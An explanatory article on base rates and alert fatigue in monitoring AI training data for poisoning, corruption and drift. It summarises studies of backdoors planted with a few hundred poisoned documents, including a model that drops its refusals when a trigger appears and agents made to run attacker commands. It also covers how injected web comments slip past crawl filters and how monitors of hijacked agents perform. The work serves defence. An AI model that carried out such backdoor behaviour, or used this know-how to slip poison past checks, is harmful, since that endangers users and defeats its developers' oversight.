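# Base rates and alert fatigue in monitoring AI training data for poisoning and drift

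## What does a training-data monitor watch for, and what is an alert?

A machine-learning model learns from examples, such as web pages and books for a language model, or records of what people clicked and watched for a film recommender. Organisations that train these models collect more examples than their staff could read, and much of the material comes from strangers or from software that sometimes breaks. Many organisations therefore run a monitor, a program that scores incoming data and raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. They use monitors to find poisoning (deliberate tampering), corruption (accidental damage) and drift (change over time, whether harmful or not). How much a monitor helps depends on how often its alerts are right and whether people still act on them after many false alarms.

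### Two settings

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a vast body of unlabelled text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, task-specific datasets, such as questions paired with good answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open language models, describes pre-training on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, computer code and other material. The developers then trained the models on another 100 billion tokens, chosen for quality and heavy in mathematics and programming, and then on 50 or 100 billion more that included many long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger model, and the later stages, including fine-tuning, took about nine more.

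Outsiders can reach the data at either end of this process. Anyone can put up a web page that a crawler may collect, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that scraping many public sources makes models more vulnerable to poisoning. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that researchers have studied the feasibility of this second route less.

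Developers of recommendation models work on a shorter cycle, often retraining daily on fresh data because tastes shift and new items keep arriving. Netflix engineers do this with a model that assembles the home page. Each day, according to *GenPage* (2026), they continue training the previous day's version on the latest day's data, mixed with a sample of older data. In *X-split Argus* (2026), developers froze a model that predicts clicks and tested it on days progressively further from its last training data. The model's lead over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day of delay. They now fine-tune it daily on the most recent three days of data. New events influence live predictions within about one to two days, so a check on the data has to finish before then.

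Engineers store such data in partitions. A partition is one time slice of a growing dataset, usually a day, and the monitor validates it as a whole. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes partitions at Meta that can reach several petabytes, with tens of thousands of features. A feature is one column of the table, such as the number of views a photo has had. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of product teams at Google share a validation system that checks several petabytes of data a day.

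### Poisoning, corruption and drift

Poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what a model learns. An attacker may want to make the model worse at everything or to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor using documents that each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public-domain text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt and wrote normally otherwise. To confirm the effect, the researchers gave the model the same prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable the text is. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot run that comparison, so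 the usual tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor.

Poisoned examples can be fluent text, which a filter for garbled text would not reject. In a fine-tuning experiment, the same researchers paired harmful questions with compliant answers when the questions contained a trigger, and with refusals when they didn't. The resulting model refused harmful requests unless the trigger appeared. Attackers can also target models that are continually updated. NIST describes several large campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam classifier, which Google kept updating on newly received messages.

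Corruption is accidental damage to data. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a mobile app whose feedback logging breaks, so that the features computed from it turn into nulls or −1 until an engineer repairs the logging. Repairs often take longer than the interval between retraining runs, so the model may train on the damaged columns. The routine safeguard is to test each new model on some recent data held back from training, but the new model passes because the held-back data probably has the same damage. Once the logging is repaired, the correct values no longer match what the model learned from the broken ones, and its predictions get worse a second time.

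In a dataset with tens of thousands of columns, something is nearly always broken, but much of the breakage doesn't affect the model's performance. Shankar and colleagues therefore count a partition as corrupted only if a model retrained on it then performs worse by a margin that an engineer sets, such as accuracy 5% below the average of the previous seven days. By that standard, a ruined column that the model hardly uses is not an anomaly, and an alert about it is a false alert. To compare the error rates of two monitors, a reader needs to know what each team counted as a true anomaly.

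Drift is a change over time in the distribution the data come from, and it may or may not be harmful. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) distinguish several forms in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of how organisations monitor models in use. Feature drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs X. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between those inputs and the outcome Y that the model tries to predict. A shop that gains many older customers sees feature drift, which its model may handle well. If customers of every age change their behaviour, the shop has concept drift, and the model's predictions will usually get worse. Concept drift is also harder to detect, because the true outcomes may arrive late or never.

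In the survey's worked example, page visits by younger users suddenly drop in the data that feed a model of which customers are likely to leave. The right response depends on the cause. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the team should do nothing. If a competitor's sale has drawn younger users away, the model needs retraining. If somebody changed the format of a table without telling anyone, the drop is an artefact. The data then need repair, and retraining on them would do harm. (This last case is corruption, which Leest and colleagues also call "unnatural drift".) The drop looks the same in all three cases, so an engineer can tell them apart only with information from elsewhere, such as the marketing calendar and the data pipeline's error logs.

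### From a score to an alert

Suppose a crawler collects a page from a small forum, and the page enters a pipeline like the one in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a language model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. A program first drops the page if its domain is on a list of known malicious domains. A classifier then scores how confidently it can identify the text as English or Chinese, and the pipeline keeps only pages with high scores. Another classifier looks for content that the developers' policy prohibits. The pipeline flags and immediately deletes any page that fails one of these checks, and at this scale nobody could read what the filters remove. Because the filters select for language, policy and quality, a poisoned page in fluent English on an unlisted domain could pass all of them.

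A signature check looks for known bad patterns or violations of predefined rules. For example, it might flag a domain that appears on a list of malicious domains, or a negative number in a column of ages.

A behavioural detector flags data that differ from what it has learned is normal, or flags them for their effect on a model. One early method, which NIST calls Region of Non-Interest, excludes a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy.

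A daily partition takes a different path from the forum page. The monitor begins by reducing each column to a few summary numbers, among them completeness, the share of rows in which the column has a value. It then compares today's figure with the average of the previous seven days:

change = (today's value − seven-day average) ÷ seven-day average

If a column usually has values in 98% of rows but a logging fault reduces that to 60% today, its completeness has changed by (0.60 − 0.98) ÷ 0.98, a fall of about 39%. The monitor can use that figure as the column's score or combine the changes in all the columns into one score for the day. An early system at Meta scored columns separately and notified the on-call engineer whenever a column's completeness fell by more than 30%, so this fault would have triggered a notification. This method partly resembles both kinds of detector, because an engineer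 chose the 30% limit in advance but recent data define what is normal.

The team decides what happens after a flag. The pipeline may remove the flagged data automatically, as it does with the forum page. It may halt retraining or keep a newly trained model out of service, so that the previous version stays in use. Or it may send the flag to a person to investigate, and only flags sent to a person count as alerts. At Meta, an on-call engineer receives the alert, investigates the data and can block the new model. Removing data loses documents, halting retraining or holding back a new model lets the current one go stale, and investigating takes staff time.

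Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response among people who receive many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. Shankar and colleagues describe this happening at Meta, where the completeness rule generated so many false alerts that engineers silenced them. Some engineers got better results by tuning the threshold by hand, but this took considerable work, and the engineers eventually abandoned the method. Those alerts concerned broken columns, so the episode is direct evidence about corruption but only suggestive about poisoning. Leest and colleagues found that alert fatigue is among the main difficulties practitioners describe in interviews and case studies. They link it to thresholds that teams set without knowing enough about what is normal in their own field.

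### Measuring how often a monitor is right

Three quantities describe a monitor's accuracy. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of true anomalies that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of normal units (documents, batches or sources) that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged units that are truly anomalous. Precision matters most to the person who opens an alert, because it is the chance that the alert is real.

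For example, a detector might have a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% on a test set of 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Clean | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |
| Total | 4,505 | 5,495 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5 of the 5,000 clean ones. Of the 4,505 examples it flags, 4,500 are poisoned, so its precision is 99.9%. Half of the test set is poisoned because measuring both the detection rate and the false-positive rate takes plenty of examples of each kind. Each of those rates is calculated from one row of the table and doesn't depend on the mix, but precision uses both rows, so it changes with the base rate, the share of all monitored units that are truly anomalous.

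Each of these figures also applies only at a particular threshold. If a team lowers the threshold, the monitor catches more true anomalies but also flags more normal data, so a precision figure means little without the corresponding recall. Shankar and colleagues set the threshold where the monitor catches 90% of corrupted partitions, and report the precision there. They fix recall first because the engineers they interviewed at Meta explicitly asked for a minimum recall. A monitor that misses most failures is useless to those engineers. They also had an implicit minimum precision, below which they would stop paying attention to the alerts.

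## How rare are poisoned, corrupted and drifted data?

Base rates differ widely between the three kinds of anomaly. Experiments suggest that a successful poisoning attack on a language model could involve about one document in a million. Corruption is far more common when counted by daily partition, and data about people's behaviour nearly always contain some drift. The rate also depends on the unit counted. If one document in a million is poisoned, one batch in five can still contain a poisoned document.

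### How many poisoned documents does an attack need?

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports that three of four kinds of attack had a measurable effect after fine-tuning when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned. For the simplest attack, which makes a model produce gibberish, 0.001% was enough. If attackers need to poison a fixed percentage, large models are safer because they train on more data. In a 260-billion-token corpus, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

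Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage of poisoned documents matters or only their number. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

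The measure of each attack was how much the trigger raised perplexity across 300 test prompts. A rise of more than 50 means visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and were no harder to poison.

The same pattern appeared in a different attack, in which a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, for a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

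The researchers trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and they did not check whether the backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, calls the backdoors simple and the behaviours low-stakes. It says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a working backdoor in a 24-billion-parameter model. But the developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, so their result doesn't show whether 250 would have been enough.

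### From a count to a base rate

To turn the count into a base rate, assume that an average document has 1,000 tokens:

260 billion tokens ÷ 1,000 tokens per document = 260 million documents

250 ÷ 260 million ≈ 1 in 1 million

If 250 documents were also enough to poison a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the base rate would be 1 in 60 million documents. This extrapolates to a corpus nearly 60 times larger than any in the experiment.

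Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so the same reasoning gives a much higher rate. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) studied backdoors planted during fine-tuning and found that attack success levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of dataset size. Fifty examples are 5% of a set of 1,000 and 0.05% of a set of 100,000. Even the lower rate is 500 times the one-in-a-million estimate.

How much poison an attack needs also depends on the attacker's aim. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, about six times the share of poison that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The review *Challenges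 of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the increase in harmful answers as 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have missed the poisoning.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands) runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on clean data. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus and the trigger was a rare string of characters, the poisoned model they used for comparison produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. With 0.01% poison, the figure fell to 0.8%.

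The smallest dose Hu and colleagues tested, 2,500 documents or 0.0005% of the tokens, gave a figure of 1.4%. Oddly, this was slightly better than the next dose up, which they put down to noise, since they trained only one model at each of the lower doses. They didn't test 250 documents, but the steep fall between the two larger doses suggests that planting this behaviour reliably takes far more than a few hundred.

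Backdoors are also a special case. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied attacks that make a model worse in general, and they used larger shares of poison than backdoor researchers do. They compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on ordinary text and found that the relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

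Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants for a given model size and stage of training. Under this law the damage depends on the poisoned share, so adding clean data without adding poison reduces the harm. If the law holds at scale, an attacker who wants general damage has to insert more poison as the corpus grows, so the base rate does not shrink as it does for a simple backdoor.

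### Tokens, documents, sources and batches

The table compares three of these experiments by document and by token. The document shares again assume 1,000 tokens per document across the whole corpus.

| Experiment | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600M model | 12 billion | 250 | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 29,000 |
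| Souly and colleagues, 13B model | 260 billion | 250 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 620,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, lowest dose | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

Hu and colleagues' lowest dose had ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues' attack but nearly the same amount of text (about 500,000 tokens compared with 420,000), because its documents were much shorter. Anthropic points out that one long web page can hold as much poisoned text as many short ones.

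The poisoning rate also depends on which tokens a researcher counts. *Gaperon* reports that the trigger words make up 0.00005% of all training tokens, or one in 2 million. Souly and colleagues counted every token in a poisoned document, so the poison in their 13-billion-parameter model looks more common, even though the Gaperon developers used about 100 times as many poisoned documents for each trigger.

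A monitor may score larger units than documents. Suppose a developer splits the 260 million documents into 1,000 batches, and the 250 poisoned documents land in them at random. The chance that a given batch contains at least one is:

1 − (999/1,000)^250 ≈ 22%

The base rate for batches is now more than one in five. A batch-level alert would be right far more often than a document-level alert from a monitor with the same error rates, but somebody would then have to search 260,000 documents, usually for a single poisoned one. A poisoned batch is also hard to recognise, because nearly everything in it is normal. If all 250 poisoned documents came from the same website, a monitor that scored sources would need to detect only one bad source, and the base rate would depend on the number of websites in the corpus.

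### How much injected text reaches the training set?

An attacker who posts text on the public web doesn't control what a crawler collects or what the developer's filters remove. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text would be collected and kept if an attacker posted it as public comments on other people's web pages. The researchers used stored copies of pages, so they added nothing to live websites.

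They first scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in many training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with test text. The software that extracts readable text from a page kept 71.9% of these insertions. Three sets of filters followed, for basic formatting, for English and for quality, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all three. Multiplying the stages gives the chance that a page in the crawl could both receive a comment and carry it into the training set:

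0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

This estimates what could get in and doesn't measure how much poison is there now. It is based only on the filters used for the Olmo 3 training data, and other developers' filters may be stricter. Some websites may also block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't show, which would make the true figure lower.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is larger than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the Olmo 3 data. The comparison is loose because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering.

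The filters removed about 94% of the pages that still carried test text after extraction, but they also removed about 93% of pages with ordinary comments. Precision depends on the share of poisoned pages among the comment pages that remain, and filtering hardly changed that share, even though it greatly reduced the number of poisoned pages.

Other steps in the pipeline were more selective. The extraction software didn't capture text in automated advertisements, so that text never reached the training set. Some developers use a model to rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims.

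They also trained small models to test whether such claims have an effect. When poison made up 0.001% of tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's preferred brand 63.7% of the time, up from 52.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap between it and an unpoisoned model shrank to 2.3 percentage points.

### Why the true rate is unknown

All these experiments measure how much poison an attack needs or how much could get into training data, but not how much is present in the data that developers use.

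A few real cases are on record. NIST describes spam campaigns against Gmail, which show that attackers do try to poison models in service. Some developers have also poisoned their own released models for research, including the Gaperon and Apertus families (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*). According to *Apertus* (2025), its developers wrote 50 conversations in which a trigger makes the assistant answer an English question in German, and put each into the pre-training data twice. The models trained on 15 trillion tokens, so at 1,000 tokens per document the 100 copies are about one document in 150 million, a rate known only because the developers published what they had planted.

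Counts of poisoning miss any backdoor that nobody finds, and outside attackers have good reason to hide theirs. General benchmarks did not reveal the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%.

Reading a random sample doesn't solve the problem either. To be 95% confident that fewer than one document in a million is poisoned, a team would have to read about 3 million randomly chosen documents and find no poison. At one minute per document, that would take 50,000 hours. The readers would also have to recognise poison when they saw it. A false medical claim is poisoning only if somebody planted it to mislead a model, and a planted claim may look just like one that somebody sincerely believes.

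The attacker also chooses how many poisoned documents to insert. Somebody who has read the research might insert 250, or several thousand to be safe. An attacker who inserts 100 may achieve nothing, but those documents still count as poisoned. Most attackers may never target a particular corpus. If one corpus in ten contained 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, the average base rate across corpora would be about 1 in 10 million, but no single corpus would have that rate. The other nine would contain no poisoned documents, so every poisoning alert in them would be false.

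So the one-in-a-million figure is best treated as a planning assumption. It is the poisoning rate in a corpus successfully attacked with a simple backdoor, at the largest scale Souly and colleagues tested. Researchers who study defences often use far higher rates for practical reasons. Bouger and colleagues, for instance, poisoned 1% of the training examples for each backdoor they planted, 10,000 times that rate.

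### Corruption and drift are much more common

Corruption usually damages many rows at once, so teams count it by partition. A team that validates one partition a day checks 365 a year, so one corrupted partition in a year gives a base rate of about 0.3%, roughly 2,700 times the estimate for poisoned documents.

In a wide table, at least one column is likely to break on any day. Suppose a partition has 10,000 columns, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Real columns often fail together because they share a source, so breakage would occur on fewer days but affect more columns each time. Fewer days would also count as bad under Shankar and colleagues' stricter standard, which ignores breakage that doesn't hurt the model.

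Corruption is easier to count than poisoning because nobody is trying to hide it. Engineers eventually find and repair many broken logs, and the repair records show which days were affected. A team can estimate its own base rate from these records, although the estimate will leave out any faults that nobody noticed.

The base rate of drift depends almost entirely on what a team counts as drift. If any change in the distribution counts, the rate is close to 100%, because customers' habits and the items on offer keep changing. Harmful drift is less common, and its rate depends on how much lost accuracy a team will accept. The click-prediction model in *X-split Argus* declined by about 0.05 percentage points a day, which a team that retrains daily can treat as routine. If that decline continued, a team that retrained monthly would lose about 1.5 points between updates and might reasonably count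 the same drift as harmful.

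## What does an alert mean when true anomalies are rare?

When anomalies are rare, most alerts are false, even if the monitor seldom makes a mistake. The detector in the opening example had a precision of 99.9%, but half of its test set was poisoned. If only one document in a million were poisoned, a detector with the same error rates would be right in fewer than one flag in a thousand, because there would be far more clean documents to flag by mistake.

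### Working out precision from the base rate

Suppose a monitor checks N units, and a share π of them (the base rate) is anomalous. It flags anomalies at its true-positive rate (TPR) and normal units at its false-positive rate (FPR):

true flags = π × N × TPR

false flags = (1 − π) × N × FPR

Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (π × TPR) ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

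This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of a flag given an anomaly into the probability of an anomaly given a flag. The sums are easier with odds, the ratio of true cases to false ones. Dividing the true flags by the false flags gives:

odds after an alert = odds before the alert × (TPR ÷ FPR)

The odds before the alert are π ÷ (1 − π). For the example detector, TPR ÷ FPR is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, so a flag multiplies the odds by 900 regardless of the base rate. On the test set, the odds started at 1 to 1 and rose to 900 to 1. At a base rate of one in a million, they rise only to about 1 to 1,100.

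The table applies the same detector to the base rates worked out earlier.

| Units checked | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, half of it poisoned | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 batches of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents | 22% | 99.6% |
| Fine-tuning set, 50 poisoned examples in 1,000 | 5% | 98% |
| Daily partitions, one corrupted in a year | 0.3% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning set, 50 poisoned examples in 100,000 | 0.05% | 31% |
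| Pre-training documents, 250 poisoned in 260 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.09% |

No real detector would keep the same error rates in every row, and poisoned batches would be especially hard to catch.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge probabilities by intuition, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

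Specialists also commit the base-rate fallacy. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the fallacy in 10% of them and unsuitable performance measures in a third. Accuracy, the share of all units that a monitor classifies correctly, is easy to misuse. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate on a corpus with one poisoned document in a million.

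### Axelsson's argument about network intrusion

Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that detects intruders on a computer network. He imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and users, which logs about a million audit records a day, each describing something a user or program did. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. The site has one security officer, who probably has other duties and can respond to only a few alarms.

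If the software catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the odds that an alarm is real are:

(20 ÷ 999,980) × (1 ÷ 0.00001) ≈ 2 to 1

That is a precision of 67%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the odds fall to 1.4 to 1 and the precision to 58%. Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, or 100,000 events a day, so this false-positive rate produces about one false alarm a day. The next table extends his example to higher rates.

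| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision, 100% recall | Precision, 70% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A security officer might manage 100 alarms a day if most were real. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, at most two of about 102 alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when an alarm went off. He thought most people wouldn't tolerate even half of the alarms being false. Nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships.

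Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how useful an intrusion detection system can be. Under the odds formula, a system that catches 70% of intrusions would improve the odds that an alert is real by a factor of only 1.43 if it caught them all. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would improve those odds tenfold, and another such cut would improve them tenfold again. He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions a site expects to detect, rather than with the number of harmless events, which makes almost any detector look good.

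A recent test of a monitor for AI agents fits this pattern. The monitor looks for agents that an attacker has hijacked with instructions planted in the material they read. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) ran the same monitoring prompt on two language models. On one set of recorded sessions, the first model flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones, while the second flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 9.6% of the first model's alerts would be correct, compared with 32% of the second's. On another set of sessions, the first model had the lower false-positive rate, and a larger share of its alerts would be correct.

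### Do his assumptions hold?

Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and asked for measurements. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, obtained some from the security team of a US supercomputing centre, whose network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. Investigators confirmed 11 successful attacks in that period, about one every five months. Yang and colleagues put the share of alerts connected with those attacks at 0.01%. (The alerts they list attack by attack add up to only about 1,150, which is closer to 0.001%, but the logs for two attacks are missing.)

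Axelsson had counted attempted intrusions, though, not only successful ones. Counting failed attacks too raises the precision of the 2020–2022 alerts from about 0.01% to at least 27%. Another 49% of the alerts were "benign triggers", which correctly matched a rule but had an innocent explanation, such as the centre's own security scans. Counting those as well raises the precision to about 76%. Teams that monitor training data must likewise decide whether an alert counts as correct when it flags a broken column that the model barely uses.

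Ten records per intrusion was a reasonable guess at the average, but the real attacks varied widely. One produced 1,101 related alerts. Another, cryptocurrency mining from an internal account, produced a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. Four of the 11 attacks produced no relevant network alert, and the centre learned of them from users or other sources. Missed attacks can therefore matter as much as false alarms, but Axelsson's conclusion covers only whether people can use the alerts they get.

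Axelsson also predicted that computers would generate more and more log data while intrusions would not keep pace. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the calculation for a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day, a volume recorded in 2011. That is about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks send data) an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can handle about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is an extreme case because it treats every flagged packet as a separate alert, and Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when analysts examine whole sessions. His more telling finding is that, in the best case, false-alarm rates had fallen tenfold since Axelsson wrote, while traffic had grown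 by much more.

Axelsson compared his target false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published tests of real detectors. Several, including all the anomaly detectors, had rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The best systems based on known attack patterns came close to the target, but the main test used simulated traffic that he could not examine, so he left open whether they would do as well on a real network. A year earlier, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) had doubted that even these systems could reach the target.

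### Searching 260 million documents

The formula applies to training data without any change, but poisoned documents are probably rarer than Axelsson's intrusions. In the corpus of 260 million documents discussed earlier, 250 are poisoned, which makes them about 20 times as rare as the intrusion records at his imaginary site. The example detector gives:

true flags = 250 × 0.9 = 225

false flags = 259,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 260,000

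precision = 225 ÷ 260,225 ≈ 0.09%

If each flagged document takes five minutes to review, the whole set takes about 21,700 hours, or roughly 12 years of full-time work for one person. A reviewer would read 480 documents in a 40-hour week, come across a poisoned one about every two and a half weeks, and have to recognise it after more than a thousand false alarms.

For a precision of 50%, the detector could make only as many false flags as true ones:

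FPR = 225 ÷ 259,999,750 ≈ 9 in 10 million

This is less than one-thousandth of the detector's actual rate. Perfect recall would add only 25 true flags, raising precision from 0.09% to 0.10%. The table shows the effect of lower false-positive rates with recall held at 90%.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 260,000 | 0.09% | 21,700 |
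| 1 in 10,000 | 26,000 | 0.9% | 2,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 (Axelsson's target) | 2,600 | 8% | 235 |
| 9 in 10 million | 225 | 50% | 38 |

The true gains would be smaller, because raising the threshold usually costs some recall. Combining detectors can also help, if they make different mistakes.

The total number of flags is not enough to tell whether somebody has attacked the corpus. A clean corpus would produce about 260,000 flags, and the poisoned one about 225 more. But the total would typically vary by about 500 from one clean corpus to the next, even if the detector's errors were independent.

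The absence of a flag also means little. Of the roughly 259.7 million unflagged documents, 25 are poisoned, so an unflagged document is almost certainly clean, but poison is so rare that this was already true before the check. Axelsson found the same for his network and called it the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

These figures are discouraging only if a person has to read the flagged documents. Automatically deleting all 260,225 would remove 90% of the poison and 0.1% of the corpus.

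### A small test on poisoned conversations

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a monitor on training data at three base rates of poisoning. They mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, took a random sample of 100 from each mix and had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for concern. They then checked how many conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

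| Share poisoned | Rated 5 | Poisoned | Not poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% |

The monitor gave two ordinary conversations in each sample the top rating. Each sample should have held about 88 to 97 ordinary conversations, so the false-positive rate stayed near 2%. Precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find.

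The odds formula predicts a similar fall in precision. If the first sample contained the expected 12 or 13 poisoned conversations, the monitor caught about 40% of them, and a top rating multiplied the odds of poisoning by about 17. That multiplier gives a precision of about 54% for the second mix and 36% for the third, compared with the observed 60% and 33%.

The counts are far too small to establish any of this. One more false flag in the last sample would have reduced the precision from 33% to 25%. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 91% for one success in three and 29% to 96% for five in seven, so the two mostly overlap. Two false flags in 97 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.3% to 7%. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the test, which only illustrates it and gives a rough idea of how good this monitor is. All three base rates are also tens of thousands of times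 higher than one in a million.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Researchers often summarise a detector with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is 0.5 for a detector that scores units at random and 1 for one that scores every anomaly above every normal unit. Neither rate depends on how common anomalies are, so the curve is useful for comparing detectors tested at different base rates, but it cannot show how many alerts will be false.

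One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of normal sessions. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so around 80% of the sessions it flagged were attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one, but its ROC curve would be the same. Abbasi and colleagues also examined 11 published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

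The scale of a ROC plot also makes very low false-positive rates hard to read. On a plot ten centimetres wide, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge. The rate needed for 50% precision in the 260-million-document corpus is less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from it. Two detectors could have curves that look identical even though one would raise a thousand times as many false alerts as the other.

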